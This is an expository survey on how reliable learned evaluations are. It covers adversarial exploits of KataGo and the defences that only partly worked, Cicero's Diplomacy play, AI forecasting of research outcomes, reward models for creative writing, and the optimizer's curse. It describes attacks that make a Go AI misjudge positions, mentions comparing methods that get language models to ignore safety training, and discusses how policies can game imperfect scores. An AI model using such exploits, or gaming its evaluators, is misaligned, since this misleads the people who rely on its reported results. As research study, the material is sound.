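A value network can be well calibrated over ordinary games and still be highly confident in a lost position. If KataGo won from 99% of the positions where it estimated a 99% chance of winning, an opponent could still beat it regularly by steering every game toward the other 1%. Self-play may also hide such errors, because the value network learns to predict games between copies of the same program. If neither copy can capture a ring, the ring survives and the result appears to confirm the evaluation.

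### Defences that only partly worked

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own method, after much more training. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's usual convolutional one. KataGo's developer had suspected that the convolutional network learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule failed on large groups.

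| Defence | Games lost to earlier adversaries | Games lost to a newly trained adversary, with 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | None against the original | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% against the original, with 512 simulations per move | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. These adversaries still used rings, though, with differences in shape and position that people find no harder to handle. KataGo had learned to deal with the examples in its training data, but not with rings in general.

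One adversary found an unrelated weakness. It led KataGo to give away two stones as if it could win them back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented the recapture. KataGo lost 91% of these games with 512 simulations per move, even though its network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against an equal opponent with the same style is unlikely to explore strange positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this.

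Learned evaluations can also be badly wrong without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black must let White capture several stones and then capture White's stones in return. An AlphaZero-style network favoured the wrong side in some positions, in one case with a value of 0.99. The paper suggests the pattern may be too rare in the training data. Two solvers still found the answer, after searching 522,342 and 46,557 positions, so enough search can sometimes overcome a bad evaluation.

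### When success depends on other people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then reveal their moves at the same time. A promise of support is not binding, so the value of a move depends on what the other players believe and intend.

Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time with an ally's support and 10% of the time without it, while a defensive move succeeds 50% of the time. If the ally keeps its promise with probability $q$, the attack succeeds with probability

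$$0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.7q$$

At $q = 0.9$ this is 73%, and at $q = 0.4$ it is 38%. The attack is the better choice only if $q$ is above about 0.57. A program could know the exact consequences of every combination of moves and still choose badly because it misjudged the ally. Its messages also change $q$, so it has to evaluate them as well as its moves.

Self-play is a less reliable training method in a game with seven players and shifting alliances. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, though real programs such as KataGo can fall far short of it. With seven players, even the idealised form offers no such protection. Copies of one program may also learn to trust each other in ways that fail with people.

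Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy by combining a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations and writes messages that further its own plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

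Those scores measure how well the whole system played, not how accurately it predicted what people would do. Playing forty games against ordinary league players is also a much weaker test than playing an opponent trained to exploit a particular program. KataGo's weakness became apparent only against such an opponent.

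## Can a system tell which research idea will work before trying it?

A machine-learning experiment usually ends in a number that shows whether it worked, much as a game of Go ends in a score. But experiments are slow and expensive, so a research team can test only a few of its ideas. Even a modest ability to pick the better idea in advance would save a lot of time and computing power.

### Choosing between published ideas

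Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would perform better. They took each pair from a conference paper that had tested both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. A pair might be two methods for getting a language model to ignore its safety training, compared by how often they succeed. The researchers trained the model on 6,000 pairs, giving it summaries of related papers and descriptions of the ideas without their results. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than anything in GPT-4.1's original training data.

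The trained system chose correctly 77% of the time, up from 51.9% before this training. It saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right idea both times for its answer to count as correct. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and guessing once per pair and sticking with that choice would score 50%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so general ability and up-to-date knowledge of the field probably both matter.

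Human experts did worse than the system. Of 45 pairs of research ideas about language models, the system was right on 64.4% and the majority vote of five researchers on 48.9%. The best researcher on each topic, identified afterwards from the same answers, reached 60.0%. The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

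A model could do well on such a test without understanding the ideas. Authors seldom publish a method that loses to older ones, so always picking the newer idea might work well. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system, though it slightly favoured longer descriptions. The researchers also tested 289 other superficial cues suggested by a language model. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system therefore seems to use some of these cues, or features correlated with them, but does not depend on any one of them.

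A much smaller model can learn the same task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on most of 11,488 pairs of research ideas collected from public leaderboards for language tasks. Under the same strict scoring, the trained model reached 77.1% on the 869 test pairs, while GPT-5, without this training, reached 61.1%. The trained model was right about 71% of the time when the two ideas' results were fairly close and about 85% when they were further apart.

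It did much worse outside its own field. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the best-performing trained versions scored between 46% and 49%, about the same as GPT-5. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best version scored 67.5%.

Most versions also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version, which Mule and colleagues trained to explain its choices, sometimes wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Recency is a reasonable clue to which of two published methods did better, since fields improve, but it doesn't help a team choose between two ideas it has just come up with.

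### Ideas that nobody has published

Published ideas are also an unusual sample, because most failures never appear in print. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their system on unpublished ideas for prompting language models, each paired with an existing method. Researchers had carried out each idea, which took 103 hours on average. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%), a sample small enough that someone guessing at random would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

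The ideas came from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which studied how well human judgments of ideas hold up. Experts wrote some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated the others. Reviewers rated the proposals from 1 to 10. The researchers then randomly assigned 43 ideas to experts, who carried them out and wrote short papers, and a second group of reviewers rated the results. Neither group of reviewers knew which ideas came from AI.

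| Average rating | Proposal | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but their lead disappeared once people had carried them out. The finished human projects scored higher, though the difference was not statistically significant with so few projects. For individual ideas, ratings before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting as proposals tended to seem less exciting as finished projects.

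Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments to see why. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of finished projects saw the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Practical changes to the ideas explain only a small part of the drop. In six AI ideas, the experts replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money, but the gap remained when the researchers left those six out.

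A reward model trained on ratings of proposals would therefore learn what sounds promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models predict such ratings. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and selected 92 pairs in which one researcher had strongly preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance.

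Baig and colleagues found that researchers' initial opinions of proposals that answered the same question agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and the analysis kept only the judgments they felt strongly about. They disagreed most often because they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. The 77% is higher because the benchmark leaves out close calls. The labels are preferences, so neither the 77% nor the 60% measures how well anyone can predict which proposal would succeed.

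AI models also tend to be lenient. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 leading models judge whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals were sound, and the models were strongly biased toward approval, according to a later paper that cites the work.

### Forecasting the score itself

A system can also predict the result of a single experiment instead of choosing between two ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this. In its benchmark, AI models and human experts design a series of experiments to improve a result, such as how well a small language model predicts text, and a separate coding agent runs them. The researchers asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier scores in the same series.

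Because scores on different tasks have different scales, the researchers divided each error by the average size of the changes between earlier scores in the series. Suppose the last three scores were 3.40, 3.30 and 3.34. The changes are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. If the model predicts 3.315 for the next experiment and the result is 3.28, the error is 0.035, or 0.5 after scaling. Predicting no change from 3.34 would give a scaled error of 0.86. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors couldn't dominate the average.

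| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Same score as the last experiment | 0.608 |
| Same score as the best experiment so far | 0.561 |
| Estimated limit set by chance | 0.211 |

The last row exists because training the same system twice gives slightly different results. To estimate how much the results vary, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, since the coding agent might also interpret the same description differently each time.

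The latest models have closed about half the gap between the first row and the last, which implies an error of about 0.41. They predict how an experiment will turn out better than the previous scores alone would, but still miss about half of what a forecaster could in principle predict. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo.

### Forecasting and ranking one's own proposals

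In the tests so far, the forecaster mostly judged other people's ideas, but *rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) had agents judge their own. Six models each read seven recent papers about language models and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. Each proposal included a test with a threshold, such as "the new method is at least 5 percentage points more accurate". The agent then gave the probability that the result would pass and ranked its five proposals by how worthwhile they were.

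Kanke kept all 415 proposals for execution, including those the agents ranked last. A study that runs only the agents' favourites can't show whether the rejected ideas would have done better. Separate coding agents ran the experiments and delivered results for 412 proposals.

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better. Predicting the average pass rate from the other papers every time would have scored 0.240, so the forecasts were informative. The time the agents spent reading code and searching the literature did not measurably help. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five written proposals, scored 0.006 worse, with a 95% interval from 0.021 worse to 0.009 better. The average forecast of all six models, given the same limited information, scored 0.179.

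The last column of this table gives the Brier score from always forecasting the model's actual pass rate, which no forecaster knew in advance.

| Model | Tests passed | Agent's Brier score | Fresh copy's | Fixed forecast's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
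| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

In these forecasts, the two Claude models gave probabilities that were too low on average, and the other four models gave ones that were too high. Coding agents, by contrast, are usually overconfident about their patches.

The fresh copies may have done well partly because the study required each proposal to contain enough detail for another agent to carry it out. The proposals may therefore have included most of what the proposing agent knew.

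The rankings were less useful than the forecasts. Three AI auditors judged from the results which experiment in each set of five had been the most valuable. The agent's top-ranked experiment matched their choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, picking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), and in 47% of cases it was also the one written first.

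Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first. For one paper about faster text generation, the four larger models all began with the same check of an argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or in teams. The agents' top choices passed their tests 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their bottom choices.

However, whether an experiment passes its test is an imperfect measure of whether it is worth doing. Four proposals for one paper tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea, but the proposal with a threshold of 8 percentage points failed, while the three with a threshold of 5 passed. Overall, half of the soundly executed experiments that failed their tests still gave informative evidence, usually against the hypothesis. AI models made every judgment of value in the study, and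 the auditors had already seen the results, so human researchers might have preferred different ideas.

### Letting the forecast decide what to run

Kanke's agents ranked their proposals, but every proposal ran regardless of its rank. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranking to choose which proposal to run. Its research agent has 24 hours on one powerful chip to write a program that trains a model for a given task. The agent normally takes its best program so far, writes one modification and runs it. In the new version, it writes 15 modifications, a language model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and only the winner runs. The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the modifications and judges them.

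The researchers chose comparisons because language models had predicted scores unreliably in early trials. They tried two kinds of judge. One only reads the candidates and the results of earlier programs. The other also receives the findings of five-minute pilot experiments, in which an agent runs simplified versions of the candidates. The table gives the average final result on 20 tasks, where a score of 1 matches the best result published by the time the benchmark came out.

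| How the agent chose among its modifications | Final score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading them | 0.711 |
| By running short pilots as well | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the one with the best validation score | 0.748 |

The last method is only a benchmark, because it ignores the time spent on the 14 losing candidates. Reading closed about 40% of the gap between random choice and this benchmark of perfect information about the next step, and pilots closed about 70%. Runs with either judge reached the random agent's final score after roughly 15 hours instead of 24. But the evidence for an overall improvement is fairly weak, because a run with either judge beat a run without one only about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%.

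Foster and colleagues also measured how often the judges were right, using 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. They counted a program as the better of its pair if it led to the higher score after further modifications. Three leading models that only read the programs were right 65% to 67% of the time, and a fourth judgment that considered all their reasoning was right 69% of the time. With five-minute pilots, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time, and with four-hour pilots it was right 84% of the time.

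Pilots thus improved the choice more than extra opinions did. But pilots could also mislead the judges, who did worse when the pilots left out the gradual adjustment of the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) or simplified how the program varied its training data, because the full programs often depended on those details.

### Why weak forecasters can be good experimenters

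AI models can already outperform human experts at running a series of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and experts the same eight research problems, the same coding agent and 40 hours of computing time. The experts designed their experiments without AI help, and the comparison uses the best expert attempt on each problem. The model's advantage is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs, so if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the advantage is 2.

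The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average advantage of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about \$280 per attempt, versus about \$9,100 for an expert. Since December 2025, leading models' advantage has doubled every three months, while their forecasts of individual results have improved slowly.

Part of the explanation is that an experimenter doesn't have to know in advance which idea will work. Suppose an agent can try ten ideas, each with a 15% chance of improving its result. If it measures every outcome and keeps the best, the chance of at least one improvement is $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%$. Modest skill at picking ideas might raise the chance for each one from 15% to 20%, and the total to 89%. Without measurements, the agent would have to commit to a single idea, with a 15% or 20% chance of success. In this example, measuring outcomes improves the agent's chances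 far more than forecasting them does.

Foster and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their agent chose each next step at random but still scored 0.684, because it measured each program after running it and built on the best one. Choosing the best of 15 steps every time would have raised the score by only 0.064.

Good experiments are also hard to predict by design, because an agent learns little from checking a result it is already 99% sure of. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds gets an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 on experiments with even odds, but 0.01 on those with a 99% chance of passing. An agent could therefore improve its forecasting record by proposing experiments with obvious results, but this would make it a worse researcher. Kanke told the agents that an experiment is useful only if its outcome isn't obvious.

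The answer also depends on what counts as good research. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems have a clear score and reward steady refinement. They had a model classify 540 final submissions, and it found none with an essential component that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods. An agent can do well on such problems by trying things and watching the score, even if it can't tell which of five research directions is the most valuable.

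Models still have weaknesses as experimenters. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether its result held up. Thinking for longer between experiments may help. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It also used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18), though this gain could be due to chance.

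Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether good experimenting depends on measurements by hiding how they would score the work on four problems and giving the models no scores along the way. Claude Opus 5.0's advantage over the experts, who had worked with scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Drops of roughly half are what one would expect if measurements matter, but with only four problems, neither was statistically significant.

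Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and scores on that part often didn't predict scores on the hidden test well.

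## How reliable are learned scores for creative writing?

An agent that can't see how its experiment will be scored can still build its own test, because it has some idea of what the score measures. To build a test for a short story, someone first has to decide whose judgment counts.

Suppose two writers answer the prompt "A lighthouse keeper finds the lamp already lit". Story A is a comic ghost story with a twist in the last line. Story B is told entirely through logbook entries, and the reader slowly realises from them that the keeper is dead.

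| Meaning of success | Invented evidence | Better story |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Forum members give A 400 votes and B 60 | A |
| Expert judgment | A magazine editor buys B | B |
| One reader's pleasure | A tired reader wants to laugh | A |
| Originality | Thirty other entries also end with a ghost, but none uses a logbook | B |

A reward model trained on forum votes could predict popularity well but still predict poorly what an editor will buy. Real measures of success also differ from one another. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected votes, gatekeepers' decisions and experts' selections in seven fields for *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. In academic research, the criteria that predicted citations and those that predicted prizes had a rank correlation of only 0.47.

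### Predicting votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from votes on a Reddit forum where members write stories in response to shared prompts. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the later one had clearly more votes. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict which story had more. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

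The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. The best trained reward models reached 78%, but accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained models to write out their reasons first. The controls on the data also affected accuracy. A small reward model trained on far more pairs levelled off at 70% without the control for length, and at 65% without the controls for both length and posting time.

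Fein and colleagues then tested a trained reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. The reward model's scores therefore helped predict which new stories people preferred, but the margin was small given that each pair came from the top and bottom of its ranking of 64 stories.

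The 57% figure may be lower partly because it is based on individual readers' choices, which are harder to predict than forum votes that combine many readers' opinions. For example, if 60% of all readers prefer story A, a model that picks A will match a randomly chosen reader's preference 60% of the time, but the majority preference of an 11-person panel 75% of the time.

### Predicting trained raters' judgments

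*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tests judgments of style and creativity on texts without obvious errors. Twenty language models responded to requests in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the two responses' scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not too different. The final benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

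Four ordinary reward models, which output only a number, averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that generates reasoning before its verdict, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

But that conclusion depends heavily on one model. Two other reasoning reward models from the same family scored only 57% and 63% in English. General language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with extended reasoning did no better than those without it. In LitBench, reasoning made trained models worse. Something else about the top model, such as its training data, may explain its score.

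The 52.7% figure also calls for some caution. One of the four ordinary models was built to score mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. A third model scored 62.6% in English, well above chance on 1,200 pairs. The texts were also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a bias toward longer texts could have raised some scores.

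### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The most obvious difference is training data. LitBench's 78% comes from reward models trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum. Ying and colleagues tested existing reward models that had not been trained on their annotators' preferences.

Training on stories does not always solve the problem, however. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model and a reasoning one, both starting from the same language model, on story comparisons labelled partly by screenwriters and partly by other language models. On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the ordinary model agreed with the labels 54.1% of the time and the reasoning model 68.3%.

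The source of the labels probably also matters. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever joke, which may be easier to detect than the qualities professionals look for. Votes also reflect things other than quality. Spangher and colleagues trained a model to predict votes on stories from the same forum, and its AUROC fell from 0.79 toward 0.73 as they corrected for more misleading cues.

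Finally, the texts in WritingPreferenceBench may be harder to tell apart. They all came from language models and had passed a filter for errors, while LitBench's test stories came from people of varying skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 73% on those stories to chance on GPT's stories, which fits this explanation, although the labels also changed from forum votes to crowd workers' choices. The studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes.

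### Newer judges and written criteria

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which tests newer judges on several kinds of long document. Its creative-writing part reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, along with their labels. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning, and GPT-5.2 scored 53%. The average was 58%, and giving the judges a rubric did not change it.

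Many verdicts depended on which text came first. When the researchers swapped the order, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position again, and therefore the other text, in 62% of pairs. Each such pair counts as half right. Its overall accuracy was 58.4%, so if $a$ is its accuracy on the remaining 38% of pairs,

$$0.62 \times 0.5 + 0.38\,a = 0.584, \qquad a \approx 0.72$$

A system could treat reversed verdicts as inconclusive and trust only the stable ones, but this would not help with every judge. Kimi-K2.6 reversed its verdict on only 11% of pairs, yet by the same calculation it was right on just 57% of the others.

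Stronger models than these judges are now available, and they may do better. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that, among 74 models, those that scored higher on a set of creativity tests also tended to rate creative work more as people do, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation fell to 0.34 after accounting for the models' general reasoning and knowledge.

Rubrics may have helped so little because people can't easily put into words what they like about a story. Spangher and colleagues used language models to search for written criteria that predict votes, such as whether small tensions keep the reader going. Even with 144 criteria, the AUROC was only 0.67, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for a model that learned directly from the stories. When the two methods chose different stories for the same prompt, the direct model's choice was 1.5 times as likely as the criteria's choice to be the voters' favourite.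 But the written criteria were just as good as the direct model at predicting which stories experts would list as the best.

### How much do readers agree?

No score can match human ratings perfectly if the raters disagree. *CLIN* (2026) had five people rate short Persian literary texts and measured the reliability of their average rating, where 1 means that another five raters would give the same averages. Reliability was 0.395 for originality and 0.489 for overall creativity.

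If the average rating has reliability $R$, even a scorer that knew the average opinion of an unlimited number of such raters could expect a correlation of only about $\sqrt{R}$ with it. For originality, that is $\sqrt{0.395} \approx 0.63$. A single rater is much less reliable than the average of five:

$$R_1 = \frac{R}{5 - 4R} = \frac{0.395}{5 - 1.58} \approx 0.12$$

Readers also disagree about qualities other than originality. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites earlier work in which three people rated stories on six criteria. The reliability of their average ratings was 0.28 for surprise and 0.29 for coherence, and only complexity exceeded 0.5. The paper's own ratings of retold stories were mostly more reliable, at 0.64 for how much a text reads as a story and 0.36 for whether it is logical. Agreement therefore depends on the texts and on what raters are asked. It is also likely to be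 higher on benchmarks such as WritingPreferenceBench, which leave out pairs where the annotators saw little difference.

Asking more readers makes the average score more stable but doesn't make the readers agree. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) argues that disagreement about creative work often reflects real differences in judgment rather than careless rating. If so, a reward model trained on one reader's choices could predict that reader's judgments better than any model of the average score.

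### Training writers on the scores

A learned score that is right only two-thirds of the time can still improve a language model's writing, because its errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. The best evidence comes from Li, Lei and colleagues, who used their reward model, which was 68.3% accurate, to train a 72-billion-parameter language model to continue stories from an outline and character profiles. People then compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

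| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model after standard training with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The standard training in the second row also used different weights for its examples. When the researchers changed only the reward model, people preferred the version trained with the reasoning reward model 62.7% of the time.

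*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, measured its main gains on long-form writing with another model. It trained a judge on LitBench's pairs and 6,000 examples from a dataset of short Chinese greetings. The judge writes criteria to suit the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, then compares two texts. The largest version scored 80.7% on LitBench, slightly above the original trained models.

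Training the writer requires no example answers. The policy produces six responses to each request, and the judge compares each response with another of the six, giving it a reward of 2 if it wins or −2 if it loses. The policy also loses reward for writing a text of the wrong length, planning a short text, or failing to plan a long one.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks, from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. The largest gain was in literature and art, from 73.7 to 80.8. A critic model gave these scores. If it favors the same features as the judge used in training, Qwen3-8B could score higher by producing those features without human readers liking its writing more.

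Repeating the evaluation doesn't remove this problem. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which also uses model judges to evaluate creative writing by trained models, collects seven times as many verdicts to average out random variation. The paper acknowledges that the extra verdicts can't settle real ambiguity about which text is better. They also can't correct a preference that the judge shows every time.

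Human evaluation can also reveal what a writing score leaves out. In *RLMR* (2025), people assessed 200 texts from models trained in different ways. The model trained only on a writing reward model produced fewer satisfactory texts than models whose reward also checked whether the text met the request's requirements. Its texts followed instructions less well and had weaker content.

### Does the writing become more alike?

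Training on a single score can reduce variety even when the score is accurate. Suppose 40% of readers like only stories with twists, 30% only quiet stories and 30% only comic ones. A policy rewarded for pleasing the average reader would do best to write only twist stories, which please 40% of readers. If each reader got one story at random from an equal mix, only a third would be pleased. But if readers could choose from three stories, all of them would find one they like in the mix, whereas 60% would like none of three twist stories. Training can therefore make each story more likely to please while making the whole collection worse. If the score is imperfect, training too hard on it also teaches the policy the score's mistakes.

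Comparing stories one pair at a time can't detect a loss of variety. The model trained by Li, Lei and colleagues could win 72.4% of its comparisons even if it told much the same kind of story every time. Measuring variety requires comparing many outputs from the same model, ideally for the same prompt.

*RISE-RL* (2026) compared the variety of writing from the original model, one trained on rubric scores, and one trained with the paper's own method, which encourages selective exploration. But a DeepSeek model judged the variety, so the results don't show whether people would notice the difference.

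Work by Spangher and colleagues suggests which writing habits a rubric might encourage. They had three language models write stories in several styles, then ranked the stories both by written criteria and with the model trained directly on readers' votes. For a prompt about a necromancer, the written criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The direct model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. Across 7,236 stories, the criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the direct model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The researchers didn't train a writing model on either score, but a policy rewarded only for meeting the written criteria would get little reward for preserving the qualities they miss.

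## Why does choosing the highest score make its errors worse?

When a reward model scores 64 stories, one may score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it. Choosing the highest score therefore selects for error as well as quality.

### The optimizer's curse

Planners face the same problem when they estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors in each one average out to zero. In their example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is 0.85 more than the chosen option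 is worth. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations.

An agent's candidates differ in quality as well as in how far the reward model misjudges them. Suppose each candidate's true quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and its score is $s = q + e$. The variances add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, so the winner's expected score is

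$$\sqrt{2} \times 1.766 \approx 2.50$$

Quality accounts for half the variance of the scores, so on average it also accounts for half of any particular score:

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.25, which is much better than the 0 expected from a random candidate but only half the winner's expected score. Choosing by a perfect score would give an expected quality of 1.77. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected score is 4.58 and its expected quality is 2.29, so both the quality and the overstatement are larger than before.

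Smith and Winkler use Bayesian statistics to adjust each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. In this example, that means halving every score. The same candidate still wins, but its forecast is now right on average. The adjustment can change the choice when some candidates are harder to score than others. Suppose patch A scores 2.5 with an error variance of 1, and patch B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25. The adjusted scores are 1.25 for A and $2.0 \times 1/1.25 = 1.6$ for B, so B is the better choice. Without the adjustment, the agent would tend to choose the patches its reward model scores least accurately.

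*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same overstatement for systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. When most changes are harmful, keeping only those that appear beneficial increases the overstatement. For example, if a change lowers performance by 1 point and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 0.53 points in those cases.

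### Errors that cancel the gain

When errors were normally distributed, quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Very large errors are so rare in a normal distribution that an extreme score usually requires real quality as well. Other error distributions can remove the gain entirely.

The table compares two invented reward models by the average true quality of the candidate each scores highest. The noisy model adds a standard normal error to every candidate's quality, as before. The glitchy model scores 99% of candidates perfectly, but the other 1%, good or bad, trigger a fault that adds a random amount so large that their quality no longer matters.

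| Number of candidates | Noisy reward model | Glitchy reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
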